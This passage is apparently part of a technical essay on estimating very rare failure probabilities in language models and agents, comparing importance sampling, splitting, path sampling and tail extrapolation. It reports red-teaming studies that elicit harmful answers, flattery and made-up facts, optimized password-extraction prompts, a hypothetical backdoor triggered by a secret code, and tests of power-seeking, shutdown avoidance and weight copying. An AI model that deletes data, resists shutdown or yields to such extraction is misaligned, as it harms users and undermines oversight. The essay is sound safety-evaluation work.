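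Two further adjustments keep the proposal close to the original model. At each token, the proposal can use a weighted average of the steered and original models' probabilities. The steered model can also generate just the beginning of an answer and the original model the rest, so that only the beginning affects the weight. Angell and colleagues used a tenth of their queries to choose the strength of all three adjustments, then used the same proposal for every query to a given model.

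They tested five open models on the 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, comparing 1,000 samples per request from the proposal with 10,000 from the original. Importance sampling matched random sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 10^-4 with 500. They also estimated how often two of the models flattered users or made up facts in reply to ordinary but leading questions. The advantage over random sampling was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

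As with Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B, the 10,000 random samples included harmful answers to many requests whose single answer had been harmless. They raised the number of requests with at least one harmful answer by about 260 for Llama-3.2-1B, 195 for Qwen2.5-7B and 82 for Phi-4.

But these random samples are a weak check on estimates for the rarest events. If a harmful answer has a probability of 10^-4, it will appear once in 10,000 samples on average, and the count could easily be zero or three. Angell and colleagues left out requests with a count of zero. About nine in ten requests with a true probability of 10^-5 would therefore drop out, and nearly all the rest would have a measured probability of 10^-4. They also list some much smaller estimates, including 5 × 10^-12 for one request to Phi-4, which 10,000 samples are too few to check.

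Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) got worse results from the same method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples per run and averaged five runs. The table compares the method's errors on three requests with the standard error that random sampling would have had with the same number of samples.

| Type of request | Probability of harm | Error of the steering method | Standard error of random sampling |
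|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 31% | 9% |
| Hate or harassment | 3.8% | 44% | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 129% | 28% |

In the first two rows, the proposal produced harmful answers less often than the original model, so it gave no advantage. Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, a form of splitting, and might not have tuned the proposal as well as its inventors would have. Harmful answers were also fairly common, which left little room for improvement. But the results show that an operator can't assume a 10-fold saving without checking the proposal on the model in question.

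In another experiment, Liu and colleagues estimated how often a small model writes a toxic children's story. For one opening, the probability was 1.24 × 10^-5 and each run used 14,336 samples. The steering method's estimates had a standard deviation of 3.7 × 10^-5, compared with 2.9 × 10^-5 for random sampling, but its estimate was zero in 11% of runs, whereas random sampling's would have been zero in 84%. Which method looks better depends on how heavily the tester penalizes an estimate of zero.

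They also measured what happens when a proposal leaves out some kinds of failure. They built a proposal for stories above a certain toxicity score, and its estimate was within 3% of the true value. They then lowered the cutoff in three steps, so that milder stories also counted as failures. With the same samples, the estimates were too low by 20%, 36% and 58%. An operator who broadens the definition of a failure therefore needs to rebuild the proposal.

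Even if it held up, a fixed saving of 10 to 20 times would not be enough for the coding agent. Estimating a probability of 10^-9 to within 10% would still take at least 5 billion actions and cost at least $50 million. Estimating the probability of much rarer events requires a method whose saving grows as p shrinks.

### Changing the model's weights

In Iterative Unalignment, Yang and colleagues retrain a copy of the model to fail more often and use the copy as the proposal. A retrained copy is more flexible than a model with steered activations because training can change its behavior differently in each context.

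The copy can't learn directly from failures, since at the start it produces almost none. Yang and colleagues instead train it on a surrogate, a score that training can raise even when no failure has occurred. If the failure is that a certain word appears in the output, the surrogate is the average log probability of that word at each step. A penalty keeps the copy's token probabilities close to the original's. The copy repeats the same few failures if the penalty is too small and rarely fails if it is too large. The method adjusts the penalty during training, raising it when the effective sample size is too low.

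The surrogate doesn't have to match the event exactly. For an agent that gains elevated permissions and then deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding the delete command alone. This would waste some samples on harmless runs in which the agent lacks the permissions. Leaving a type of failure out of the surrogate is much worse, because training may then make those failures even rarer. In a small experiment, they trained a copy to produce one word, and the estimates became less accurate when they also counted outputs that contained other words instead.

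The researchers tested the method on 319 events with GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, a model with about 2.6 billion parameters. In most of the events, a particular word or word fragment appeared in an output of 10, 30 or 50 tokens. These events are harmless, but their true probabilities are unusually easy to find. The researchers added up the original model's probability of writing the word at each step instead of waiting for it to appear, so every run contributed to the estimate. With about a million runs, they estimated the probability of one event at 4 × 10^-9, with a standard error below 1%.

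The table shows some results for GPT-2 Small, including the number of samples needed for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true value. The saving in computing time accounts for the time spent training the copy.

| Event | Probability | Random sampling | Iterative Unalignment | Saving in computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word in 10 tokens | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 times |
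| One word in 50 tokens | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
| Three words in order, rare | 1.3 × 10^-6 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three words in any order, rare | 3.7 × 10^-6 | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| Three words in order, common | 2.6 × 10^-3 | 1,156 | 96 | None (59 times slower) |

For single words with probabilities between 10^-8 and 10^-7, the average saving in computing time was more than 800-fold at every length and level of accuracy shown. The saving grew as events became rarer, because random sampling took longer while training time stayed the same. For common events, training took far more computing time than it saved.

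The method worked less well when an event required several words. Three words can appear in six orders, and the copy has to produce all of them in roughly the right proportions. Destroying a customer's data is probably more like writing several words than writing one. The larger model needed 1,445 samples for ten-token outputs, about four times as many as GPT-2 Small.

Yang and colleagues also tried the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, which repeatedly rewrites the ends of outputs and favors those with higher scores. It gave good estimates for two fairly common words but never produced any of the three words with probabilities below 10^-5. Such a search can pass the standard test for having run long enough even if it has found no failures.

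### What that accuracy would settle

With only 128 samples after training, the 95th-percentile error for GPT-2 Small averaged about 1.2 orders of magnitude on events with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-7, so for a typical event, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the truth. Suppose an operator could estimate the coding agent's failure probability, which has a target of 10^-9 per action, this well.

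| Estimate per action | Range for p | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-7 | 6 × 10^-9 to 1.6 × 10^-6 | Hold back |
| 10^-9 | 6 × 10^-11 to 1.6 × 10^-8 | Unsettled |
| 10^-10 | 6 × 10^-12 to 1.6 × 10^-9 | Unsettled |
| 10^-11 | 6 × 10^-13 to 1.6 × 10^-10 | Release |

The operator could release the agent if the estimate were below about 6 × 10^-11 and would hold it back if the estimate were above 1.6 × 10^-8. If the estimate fell in between, the operator would need more samples. The estimate is accurate enough to identify an agent that destroys a hundred databases a year, but not to distinguish one loss a year from five.

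Yang and colleagues also did not test the method on any probability low enough to justify release. Their rarest event had a probability of about 10^-9, and their longest outputs were a quarter as long as one of the agent's actions. The factor of 16 is an average over events, so it would be too optimistic for some of them.

Yang and colleagues trained each proposal for a single event and a single prompt, but the operator needs an average over all the situations the agent will meet. Training one proposal took 38,400 outputs. Training a separate one for each of 60,000 situations would take 2.3 billion outputs, nearly as many as the 3 billion actions in the random test. The operator would therefore have to train one proposal that works across many situations, which Yang and colleagues did not attempt. Angell and colleagues used one proposal for many requests, but with much smaller savings.

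### Accelerated road testing

Importance sampling has had more success with driverless cars. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated drivers to create dangerous situations more often than real drivers do, without changing the car under test. They then reweighted the crashes. This made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast without biasing the estimate. They also tested a real automated vehicle on highway and urban tracks, using augmented reality to add the simulated traffic.

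To calculate the weights, they needed to know how often human drivers make each maneuver, which they learned from recordings of ordinary driving. They also avoided the problem of long outputs by making the weights depend on a few decisions instead of thousands. A drive consists of thousands of small decisions, but almost none of them matter for safety. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's research center for automated vehicles, the researchers removed the long stretches in which everybody behaves as expected and kept the moments that demand action, such as another driver running a red light.

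The coding agent's operator could likewise leave the agent unchanged and make its circumstances more dangerous. Wu and Hilton's importance sampling also alters the inputs rather than the model. For example, testers could mislabel live databases as test copies a thousand times more often than customers do, then weight each resulting loss by one thousandth. They could do this without seeing the model's token probabilities. But they would need to know how often customers mislabel databases, and the test would make only the failures caused by mislabeling more common. There is a short list of things that can go wrong around a car, and decades of data on how often they happen, but no comparable record exists for the places where coding agents work.

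### Checking a proposal

The checks that take the least work use only samples from the proposal, and in the nine-token example none of them reveals the missing Bs. Testers are more likely to discover such an omission with checks that include failures from another source.

| Check | Result in the nine-token example |
|---|---|
| Find how much of the estimate comes from the largest weight | About 1%, so no warning |
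| Calculate the effective sample size | 87 out of 87 failures, so no warning |
| Repeat the estimate with fresh samples | Agreement to within about 15%, so no warning |
| Calculate the weight of a failure found some other way | A billion for an all-B output, so a clear warning |
| Estimate a commoner version of the event and compare with random sampling | 0.001 instead of 0.002 for the first three tokens, so a clear warning |
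| Build another proposal from a different surrogate | A warning if the new proposal makes Bs common |

Calculating the weight of a known failure takes little computing. The coding agent's operator could collect deletions from incident reports, from people paid to provoke the agent, and from earlier versions, and recreate each situation in a sandbox. If one of these deletions had a far larger weight than the failures in the test, the proposal would be producing too few failures of that kind. The operator should compute all the weights with the sampling settings that customers will use, because changing the temperature changes P(y).

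The comparison with random sampling takes more compute, but it doesn't require knowing in advance what the proposal misses. In the example, 100,000 random outputs would contain about 200 in which the first three tokens are all A or all B, twice as many as the proposal predicts. For the agent, the more common event might be any deletion, including those that a hosting company could reverse. The check works only if the more common event can happen in the same ways as the rare one.

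Testers can also prevent enormous weights by generating a random tenth of the outputs with the original model. If they calculate Q(y) for this mixture, no weight can exceed 10. (Angell and colleagues mix the models at every token, which gives a much looser limit because each token can multiply the largest possible weight by up to ten.) But testers using the mixture will not find the Bs in a test of ordinary size. To show with 95% confidence that they have not missed a kind of failure with a probability of 10^-9, they would need 30 billion outputs, ten times as many as with random sampling alone.

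Importance sampling is therefore better at showing that a system is dangerous than that it is safe. Overlooked failures can only add to p, so an estimate based on many failures with similar weights is roughly a minimum. If the operator estimates 10^-7 from a few hundred such deletions, the agent almost certainly misses its target, even if the test overlooked other ways of destroying data. An estimate of 10^-11 shows that the agent meets its target only if the proposal covered nearly every way the agent could fail.

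## Splitting a rare event into commoner steps

Importance sampling makes failures common by altering the system, and its estimates go wrong when the altered system leaves out a kind of failure. Splitting keeps the original system and approaches the failure in stages. Testers choose a score, s, for how close a trial came to the event, and a series of rising levels, L1 to LK, with the event itself at the top. A trial that reaches one level has also passed all the levels below it, so

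p = Pr(s ≥ L1) × Pr(s ≥ L2 | s ≥ L1) × ... × Pr(s ≥ LK | s ≥ L(K-1)).

Even when p is tiny, each factor can be large enough to measure with a modest number of samples.

### How the levels rise

Adaptive multilevel splitting chooses the levels as it goes. With 1,000 samples and a factor of 0.1 per level, the procedure is:

1. Draw 1,000 outputs from the original model and score them.
2. Set the level at the score that the best 100 outputs reach, and record a factor of 0.1.
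3. Discard the other 900 outputs and copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again.
4. Change each copy at random many times, rejecting any change that takes its score below the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches the event, then multiply the recorded factors. The last factor is whatever share of the outputs reaches the event.

The random changes in step 4 have to keep the outputs above the level in the same proportions as the original model would produce them. For text of a fixed length, testers can cut an output at a random point, let the original model write a new ending, and keep the new version only if it still meets the level. After enough rewrites, the copies are close to independent samples of the model's outputs above that level. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo.

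In the nine-token example from the importance sampling discussion, each token had a 0.1 chance of being type A, and the event was an output of nine As. A natural score is the number of As before the first token of another type. About 100 of the first 1,000 outputs begin with an A. About a tenth of the rewritten copies of those begin with two As, and so on up to nine. Multiplying the nine fractions gives about 0.1^9, or 10^-9, without anyone having to design a proposal.

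The product formula holds only if every failure passes through every level, and the score can still leave some failures out. If an output of nine Bs is just as harmful, the first level discards every output that begins with a B, and the estimate is again half the true value.

### The cost in the ideal case

Suppose that each factor equals q and that testers estimate it from n independent samples. The estimate of one factor has a relative variance of (1-q)/(qn). When these variances are small, they add up across the K levels, so the relative standard error r of the product is given by

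r² ≈ K(1-q)/(qn).

For p = 10^-9, split into nine levels that each have a conditional probability of 0.1, using 1,000 samples per level gives an r² of 0.081, or a relative error of about 28%. That takes 9,000 samples in total, whereas random sampling would need about 12 billion for the same accuracy.

The figure of 9,000 doesn't include rewrites. If each copy needs 100 rewrites to become nearly independent of the others, eight rounds of 1,000 copies take 800,000 rewrites. At one cent each, they cost $8,000, compared with about $120 million for random sampling.

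Each further factor of ten in rarity adds only one level. With a fixed number of samples per level, the cost therefore grows in proportion to the logarithm of 1/p, although the relative error also creeps up. To hold the error constant, testers must use more samples at each level as well, and the total becomes

Kn ≈ K²(1-q)/(q r²),

which grows with the square of the logarithm. The table gives the number of samples for a relative standard error of 10%, before any rewriting.

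| Probability | Levels of 0.1 | Splitting, ideal case | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 3 | 8,100 | 100,000 |
| 10^-6 | 6 | 32,400 | 100 million |
| 10^-9 | 9 | 72,900 | 100 billion |
| 10^-14 | 14 | 176,400 | 10^16 |

The saving grows as the event becomes rarer. But the ideal case requires the score to rise on the way to the event and the rewrites to reach every kind of output above each level.

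### Events with no partial progress

Suppose the coding agent has a hidden flaw that makes it wipe a database whenever a certain nine-digit code appears in its input. Each random code that testers try has a 10^-9 chance of triggering the flaw. If the agent's response changed slightly with each correct digit, testers could use those changes to score each code and find the right one in nine steps, each adding one correct digit.

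If the agent behaves identically for every wrong code, all 1,000 samples have the same score, so the testers can't pick a best 100 to copy and the level never rises. They would need about 3 billion codes for a 95% chance of hitting the right one, the same as with random sampling. A score based on the network's internal activations might help if the network compares the digits one by one, but not if it scrambles the whole code before checking it, as well-designed password software does.

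The best possible score for an unfinished output is the probability that it will end in the event. Testers can't use this score, just as they can't use the ideal proposal in importance sampling, because they would have to know p already. They use a rough approximation instead.

Data loss falls somewhere between the lock and the password. Yang and colleagues could not name a natural score for it, but the operator could try to build one from the circumstances that usually precede a deletion. Suppose that one action in 1,000 has access to live data. In one in 100 of those cases, the agent writes in its reasoning that the database is a disposable test copy, and in one in 100 of those, it issues a destructive command. Multiplying these gives 10^-7 per action, the deletion probability from the earlier example. The remaining factor, the 1 in 100 chance that nobody can restore the deleted data, comes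 from the hosting companies' records.

With 100,000 trials for the first step and 10,000 for each of the others, the relative error for deletion would ideally be about 17%. The test would cost $1,200 at one cent a trial, compared with more than $3 million for random sampling.

Both assumptions could fail here. The agent might run a cleanup script in the wrong folder without mistaking a live database for a test copy, and the estimate would not include those deletions. The first step would also produce only about 100 situations with access to live data, so the testers would copy each one 100 times. If only one customer in 5,000 has the confusing file names that lead to most deletions, those 100 situations will probably include no such customer. Rewriting the agent's commands will not change a customer's file names, so the testers would have to vary the situations too.

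### Splitting inside a network

In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2019), Webb and colleagues brought adaptive multilevel splitting to neural networks to estimate how often image models violate a safety condition. They changed the inputs in small random steps, which suits images because a pixel can be made slightly brighter. Parulekar and Liu note that text is harder because it is made of discrete tokens, which can't be changed by small amounts.

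Their method, GA-AMLS, therefore perturbs the network's activations instead of its input, specifically the final-layer vector that the model turns into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The event is that one chosen token gets the highest score. Progress toward it is easy to measure as that token's score minus the highest score among the other tokens. This difference is negative for nearly every input and reaches zero when the event happens.

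The method perturbs activation vectors, so it needs an estimate of which vectors the model is likely to produce. Parulekar and Liu collect activations from ordinary inputs, rescale them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal spread, and fit a probability distribution to them, called the prior. At each step, the method proposes a random move with a drift toward likelier vectors. It rejects moves that fall below the current level and accepts the rest with a probability that keeps the samples distributed in proportion to the prior. In tuning, moves without the drift typically gave about twice the loss, even with twice as many steps.

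The product of the factors is then the probability of the event under the prior, which can be far from its probability on real inputs. The result depends heavily on the prior's tails. Under a normal distribution, a value more than six standard deviations above the mean has a probability of about 10^-9. Under a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same mean and standard deviation, which is also bell-shaped but has fatter tails, the probability is about 3 × 10^-4. The two priors would look similar in a plot of ordinary activations, but their answers could differ by a factor of 300,000. Parulekar and Liu chose a Student-t prior, and normal priors typically had about five times the loss in tuning.

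Their prior also treats the coordinates as independent. Rescaling removes correlation, but uncorrelated coordinates can still tend to take extreme values together. Based on their diagnostics, the researchers attribute the worst underestimates to the tails of the prior rather than to too few moves. Every run of GA-AMLS used the same prior, so repeated runs agreed closely even when they were far from the truth, and more computing time would not correct the error.

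Some of the extreme vectors that the method finds may not correspond to any text. Parulekar and Liu describe GA-AMLS as a diagnostic, not a way to certify safety. They tested it on inputs of independent random tokens, and the event was always a single token. A coding agent needs many tokens and often several commands to destroy data, so no single activation vector determines whether it happens.

### Reallocating effort among partial outputs

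Weighted Ensemble sampling, which Liu and colleagues adapted from physical simulation, starts many outputs at once, pauses them at checkpoints, and generates more continuations of those that seem to be heading toward the event. The unmodified model writes all the text. Each output carries a weight so that the extra continuations don't inflate the estimated probability.

Suppose there are 1,000 partial outputs, each with a weight of 0.001, and ten of them look promising at the first checkpoint. The method puts those ten in one bin, with a total weight of 0.01, and the other 990 in another, with a total weight of 0.99. It then draws 500 copies from each bin and divides the bin's weight equally among them. Each promising copy has a weight of 0.00002, and each ordinary copy has a weight of 0.00198. If five promising copies end in failure and no ordinary ones do, the estimated probability of failure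 is 5 × 0.00002, or 10^-4.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average no matter how the testers sort the outputs into bins. Unlike adaptive multilevel splitting, the method never drops a bin, so failures that begin from unpromising text can still appear. But these failures can make the estimate erratic. One failure among the ordinary copies would add 0.00198, about 20 times the rest of the estimate.

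Bad bins do less harm than a bad proposal. In the example, the ordinary outputs still get half of the copies, so failures among them become about half as likely to appear. With ten equally filled bins, they would get a tenth of the copies. A bad proposal can make a kind of failure millions of times rarer.

The researchers sort outputs into bins, using either a score for the text so far or the model's internal activations, which earlier research had found can predict quite early whether the finished reply will be safe. Their variance formula shows that outputs in the same bin should have similar chances of ending in the event, because the method picks among them without regard to those chances. In experiments on safety tasks with small and large models, the method made estimates more efficient and reliable. The toxic-story event in those tests had a probability of about 10^-5, so the results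 are weak evidence about events at 10^-9.

Testers can also reuse the same samples if they change the definition of failure, and the estimate will still be right on average. By contrast, an importance sampling proposal built for the old definition may not work for the new one.

Yang and colleagues had less success with a related method, twisted sequential Monte Carlo. Their version also copied promising partial outputs, judging each one by generating 20 short continuations and checking how likely the target word became. On ten words with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-6, it was on average slightly less efficient than random sampling. After repeated copying, the samples all came from a few beginnings. The same signal had worked well for training a proposal in Iterative Unalignment, so it contained useful information that copying could not use. A word can appear suddenly after almost any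 text, and a beginning that makes it a hundred times more likely may still leave its probability at one in a million.

To continue one agent run in 50 ways, testers have to copy the files and databases in the agent's sandbox along with the text. They also have to set the checkpoints early enough, because copies made after the agent has decided which database to clear will mostly repeat that decision.

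### Path sampling and the hundred-million-fold claim

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, by physicists at the University of Nottingham, borrows a method called transition path sampling from statistical physics. It also rewrites the ends of outputs, but it has no hard levels. It samples from a tilted version of the model's distribution, in which an output's probability is multiplied by

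e^(-λφ),

where φ is the output's score and λ is the bias. A negative bias favors high scores, and a bias further from zero favors them more strongly. The method always accepts a rewrite that moves the score in the favored direction, and sometimes accepts one that moves it back. The researchers increased the bias in ten stages, then combined the samples from all the stages and reweighted them to recover the original distribution. The procedure needs only the model's outputs, so outsiders could apply it to a commercial model whose interface lets them continue a partial reply.

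They tested path sampling on TinyStories-8M, a model with about eight million parameters trained on simple children's stories. They asked how often the model writes text that is very hard to read, measured by word and sentence length, or text it assigns an unusually high or low probability. With about 400 million tokens for each method, path sampling reached scores far more extreme than any that random sampling produced.

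The conference slides for *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* report probabilities as low as 10^-14 from about a million samples, and call this a 10^8-fold improvement over random sampling. That figure appears to be the roughly 10^14 outputs random sampling would need to expect a single example, divided by the million samples used. It therefore measures how far into the tail the method reached, not how accurate the estimates are. Nobody has an independent value for an event that rare to check the estimate against. When the researchers compared full runs with half-length ones, some of the tail estimates changed by nearly their whole value. They concluded that these estimates were probably of the right order of magnitude.

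Yang and colleagues tested the method on five single-word events whose probabilities they knew. They used ten-token outputs from GPT-2 Small and scored them with the same average log probability that guides Iterative Unalignment.

| Known probability | Share of path samples with the word | Estimate from path sampling | Share with the word under Iterative Unalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10^-4 | 0.10% | 6.0 × 10^-4 | 62% |
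| 1.1 × 10^-5 | 0.007% | 7.4 × 10^-6 | 17% |
| 1.8 × 10^-6 | 0 | 0 | 31% |
| 1.2 × 10^-7 | 0 | 0 | 35% |
| 1.4 × 10^-8 | 0 | 0 | 26% |

A method that reached 10^-14 in one test thus found nothing below about 10^-5 in another. The tests differed in several ways.

| | Nottingham test | Yang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | TinyStories-8M | GPT-2 Small, about 120 million parameters |
| Output | 100 tokens | 10 tokens |
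| Event | A score in a given range | One word appears |
| Score used for the search | The one that defines the event | A separate signal |
| Samples | About 8 million | 128,000 |
| Bias | Chosen for the score | One schedule for all words |
| Independent check in the tail | None | Yes |

The kind of event probably matters most. Readability changes gradually, since each longer word or missing full stop makes the text a little harder to read, and the search can build on each change. A particular word is either present or absent, so although a beginning that makes it more likely raises the score, the model still has to produce the word in a single step. The Nottingham researchers warn that biasing toward a yes-or-no event will not work, and recommend substituting a measure that changes more gradually, such as a count of suspicious words for unsafe text.

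Yang and colleagues also gave path sampling little computing time, only somewhat more than one Iterative Unalignment estimate. That made the comparison between the two methods fair, but it left path sampling with far fewer samples than in the Nottingham test. For the word with a probability of 1.8 × 10^-6, 128,000 random outputs would contain 0.2 examples on average. The search had made the next most common word about six times as frequent as normal. If it had the same effect on this word, it would still have about a one in four chance of finding no examples. The failure to find this word is therefore weak evidence against path sampling, and the small increase in the other word's frequency is stronger evidence.

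A stronger bias might have helped, because even at the strongest setting, a text that made the word ten times more likely at every step became only ten times as probable. But when the Nottingham researchers used strong biases, their search often got stuck in repetitive text, including a story that repeats the syllable "ru" dozens of times, because almost any rewrite lowered the score.

The coding agent's operator should expect results closer to Yang and colleagues' than to the 10^8 figure, because a deletion, like a word, either happens or doesn't. A search that finds no deletions would also be less informative than a random test of the same size. If 128,000 random outputs contain no failures, testers can conclude with 95% confidence that p is below 2.3 × 10^-5. Path samples don't support such a bound, because they are copies and rewrites of one another and the search may never have come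 near the event. In each of Yang and colleagues' runs, only the 6,090 random outputs would support a bound, of about 5 × 10^-4.

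## Extrapolating from commoner failures

Testers can also measure how often failures occur where they are common enough to count, fit a curve to those rates, and use it to estimate the rate where failures are too rare to observe. OpenAI simulates deployment to estimate how often its models misbehave, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that this method loses resolution once the behavior is rare enough. Testers can extend a fitted curve past that point without more samples, but they have to assume that it keeps its shape where they have no data.

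### Forecasting the worst query

Jones and colleagues extrapolate across queries. Some queries are much likelier than others to draw a harmful reply, and the more queries a model receives, the worse the worst of them will probably be. Their method forecasts how bad it will be:

1. Draw m test queries from the distribution the model will meet in use, and measure each one's elicitation probability, p(x), the share of replies to that query that show the behavior.
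2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = -ln(-ln p).
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find S, the share of test queries that score at least as high. With 1,000 queries, S is 1/1,000 for the highest score and 10/1,000 for the tenth. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of queries in use. The forecast score is Q(n) = -(ln n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability of exp(-e^(-Q)). (The formula printed in the paper has the wrong sign in front of b.)

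The score maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto all real numbers, so the forecast can't exceed 1 however far testers extend the line. A probability of 10^-9 has a score of -3.03, 0.5 has a score of 0.37, and 0.99 has a score of 4.60.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three families of distribution, whatever the distribution of the draws. For one of these, the Gumbel family, ln S is nearly a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues expect elicitation scores to belong to the Gumbel family by analogy with training, where a model's loss falls as a power of the compute used. Searching more queries for a bad one is also a kind of optimization, so they expect -ln p for the worst query to fall as a power of n.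 The analogy makes the line plausible, but whether it fits a particular model has to be checked against data.

### A worked forecast

Suppose the coding agent's operator takes 1,000 situations and measures, in each, the probability that the agent's next action destroys data. The highest probability is 10^-9, the tenth-highest is 10^-10, and the fitted line passes through both. Their scores are -3.031 and -3.137, so the highest score rises by 0.105 for each tenfold increase in the number of situations. For a million situations, the forecast highest score is -3.031 + 3 × 0.105, or about -2.715, which corresponds to a probability of 2.7 × 10^-7.

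The table shows what happens if that rise is wrong by 20%.

| Rise in score per tenfold increase | Worst of 1,000 | Worst of 1 million | Worst of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.084 (20% lower) | 10^-9 | 1.0 × 10^-7 | 3.7 × 10^-6 |
| 0.105 (as fitted) | 10^-9 | 2.7 × 10^-7 | 1.6 × 10^-5 |
| 0.126 (20% higher) | 10^-9 | 6.9 × 10^-7 | 6.1 × 10^-5 |

If the estimated slope is off by 20% in either direction, the highest and lowest forecasts differ by a factor of 7 when extrapolating over three orders of magnitude and 16 over six. An error that small would be lucky, because ten scores determine the slope with a standard error of about a third, even if the tail is perfectly straight. With an error of a third in either direction, the factors rise to 24 and 107.

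### How the forecasts did

In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues tried to get Claude models to explain how to make or use ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each. The researchers made forecasts from tests of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results on much larger sets. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

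| Forecast | Queries in use | Average error of the line | Average error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 10,000 to 90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | All 100,000 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply | 10,000 to 500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the worst query, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the remaining 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Increasing the test size from 100 queries to 1,000 cut the average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. The line underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

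Those forecasts were for a fixed sentence or keyword. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 replies per query and checked whether each contained the keyword. The average error for the worst query fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, while reusing the highest value from the test gave an error of 0.47. These failures were much more common, though, since 500 replies are too few to estimate a probability far below 1 in 500.

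The other set of experiments used 107 multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's weights elsewhere. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts (the instructions a company gives a model before customers use it), and the researchers measured how often each led the same model to choose the bad answer. Forecasts for the worst prompt were off by an average of only 0.06 orders of magnitude, or about 15%. When no test prompt had made the bad answer the more likely one, the average error was 0.19 orders of magnitude. Many of these probabilities were close to 1, where errors tend to be small on a logarithmic scale. Answers to multiple-choice questions may also be poor evidence of what an agent would do with real tools.

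The longest worst-query forecast extrapolated from 100 queries to 90,000, just under three orders of magnitude. Checking a longer forecast would take millions or billions of queries. Jones and colleagues argue that forecasting for billions of queries requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But in the worked example, the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts more than doubled when the extrapolation went from three orders of magnitude to six. That calculation also assumes the tail stays straight.

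### Why forecasts come out too high or too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, work out where the errors come from. They split the difference between the forecast and the actual worst score into four parts:

forecast - actual = T + C - G + remainder.

T comes from fitting a line to a few noisy points. It is positive on average for nearly any choice a tester would make, including ten scores and a deployment up to 10,000 times the size of the test. The method treats the scores as exact, but random scatter in them tends to make the line too shallow, so the line reaches a share of 1/n at too high a score. This error is consistent with the finding that only a third of the original forecasts were too low, and an operator would usually prefer it to an error in the other direction.

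The forecast's accuracy depends on whether the tail curves. The forecast is too high if very high scores become rare faster than a straight line implies, and too low if they become rare more slowly. The tail can curve even when the distribution belongs to the Gumbel family. For example, the maximum of many draws from a normal distribution tends to a Gumbel distribution, but the logarithm of a normal tail keeps bending downward, so a line fitted to part of it overshoots.

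G is the most dangerous part. It appears when deployment includes queries from a rare group that the test missed and that are much worse than the rest. The ten highest test scores then all come from ordinary queries, so the line through them gives no information about the dangerous group. Suppose one query in 10,000 contains a trick that nearly always works. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of including none of these, while a deployment of a million queries will include about a hundred.

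Schwarzer and Niekum also examined several measures, including toxicity, on real conversations with ChatGPT. The shape of the tail varied greatly with the measure and the size of the test. A correction that works for one behavior may therefore make the forecast worse for another.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum change the model so that the line fits. They repeatedly split a pool of queries at random into a small test set and a large deployment set, use the test set to forecast results on the deployment set, and train the model to reduce the squared error of the forecast. On its own, this training often made models predictable by making them worse. For one secret password, the line had forecast a leak probability of 35% on the worst prompt, but the true figure was 93%. After training, both were about 98%. They therefore block any part of an update that would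 raise the risk on a query.

They tested the blocked version in two small settings. In one, Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, had to keep a one-word password secret. Most prompts were ordinary attempts to extract the password, and a few were strings that a computer search had optimized to extract it. Training with the blocked version reduced the squared error of the worst-prompt forecast about 60-fold, which means the error itself fell about eightfold. Training the model directly not to leak reduced the squared error less than 20-fold. Both methods cut the worst leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, but direct training changed the model's behavior on ordinary prompts far more.

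In the other setting, a small network steered through a grid to a goal while avoiding traps. About 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps, so a test set usually had none of these layouts and a deployment set had about three. The training cut the squared error 14-fold, about as much as direct training did. With a further correction to the forecast, it cut the error 52-fold, compared with 26-fold for direct training.

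Much of the gain may arise because lowering all the risks also squeezes the highest scores together, which shrinks the error even if the tail is no straighter. When Schwarzer and Niekum corrected for this effect in a further experiment, the password model's squared error was about five times larger than before training. When they limited how far training could move or squeeze the scores, the squared error fell by a factor of 4.4 for passwords and 3.2 for toxic prompts from real conversations, and most of that improvement remained after the same correction.

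The training pools also contained examples of the rare dangerous group. The researchers tested on new passwords, but the model had already been exposed to optimized strings aimed at other passwords. A developer could use this method for a known kind of failure, but the method offers much less protection against one that nobody has found.

### Predicting unseen queries without a curve

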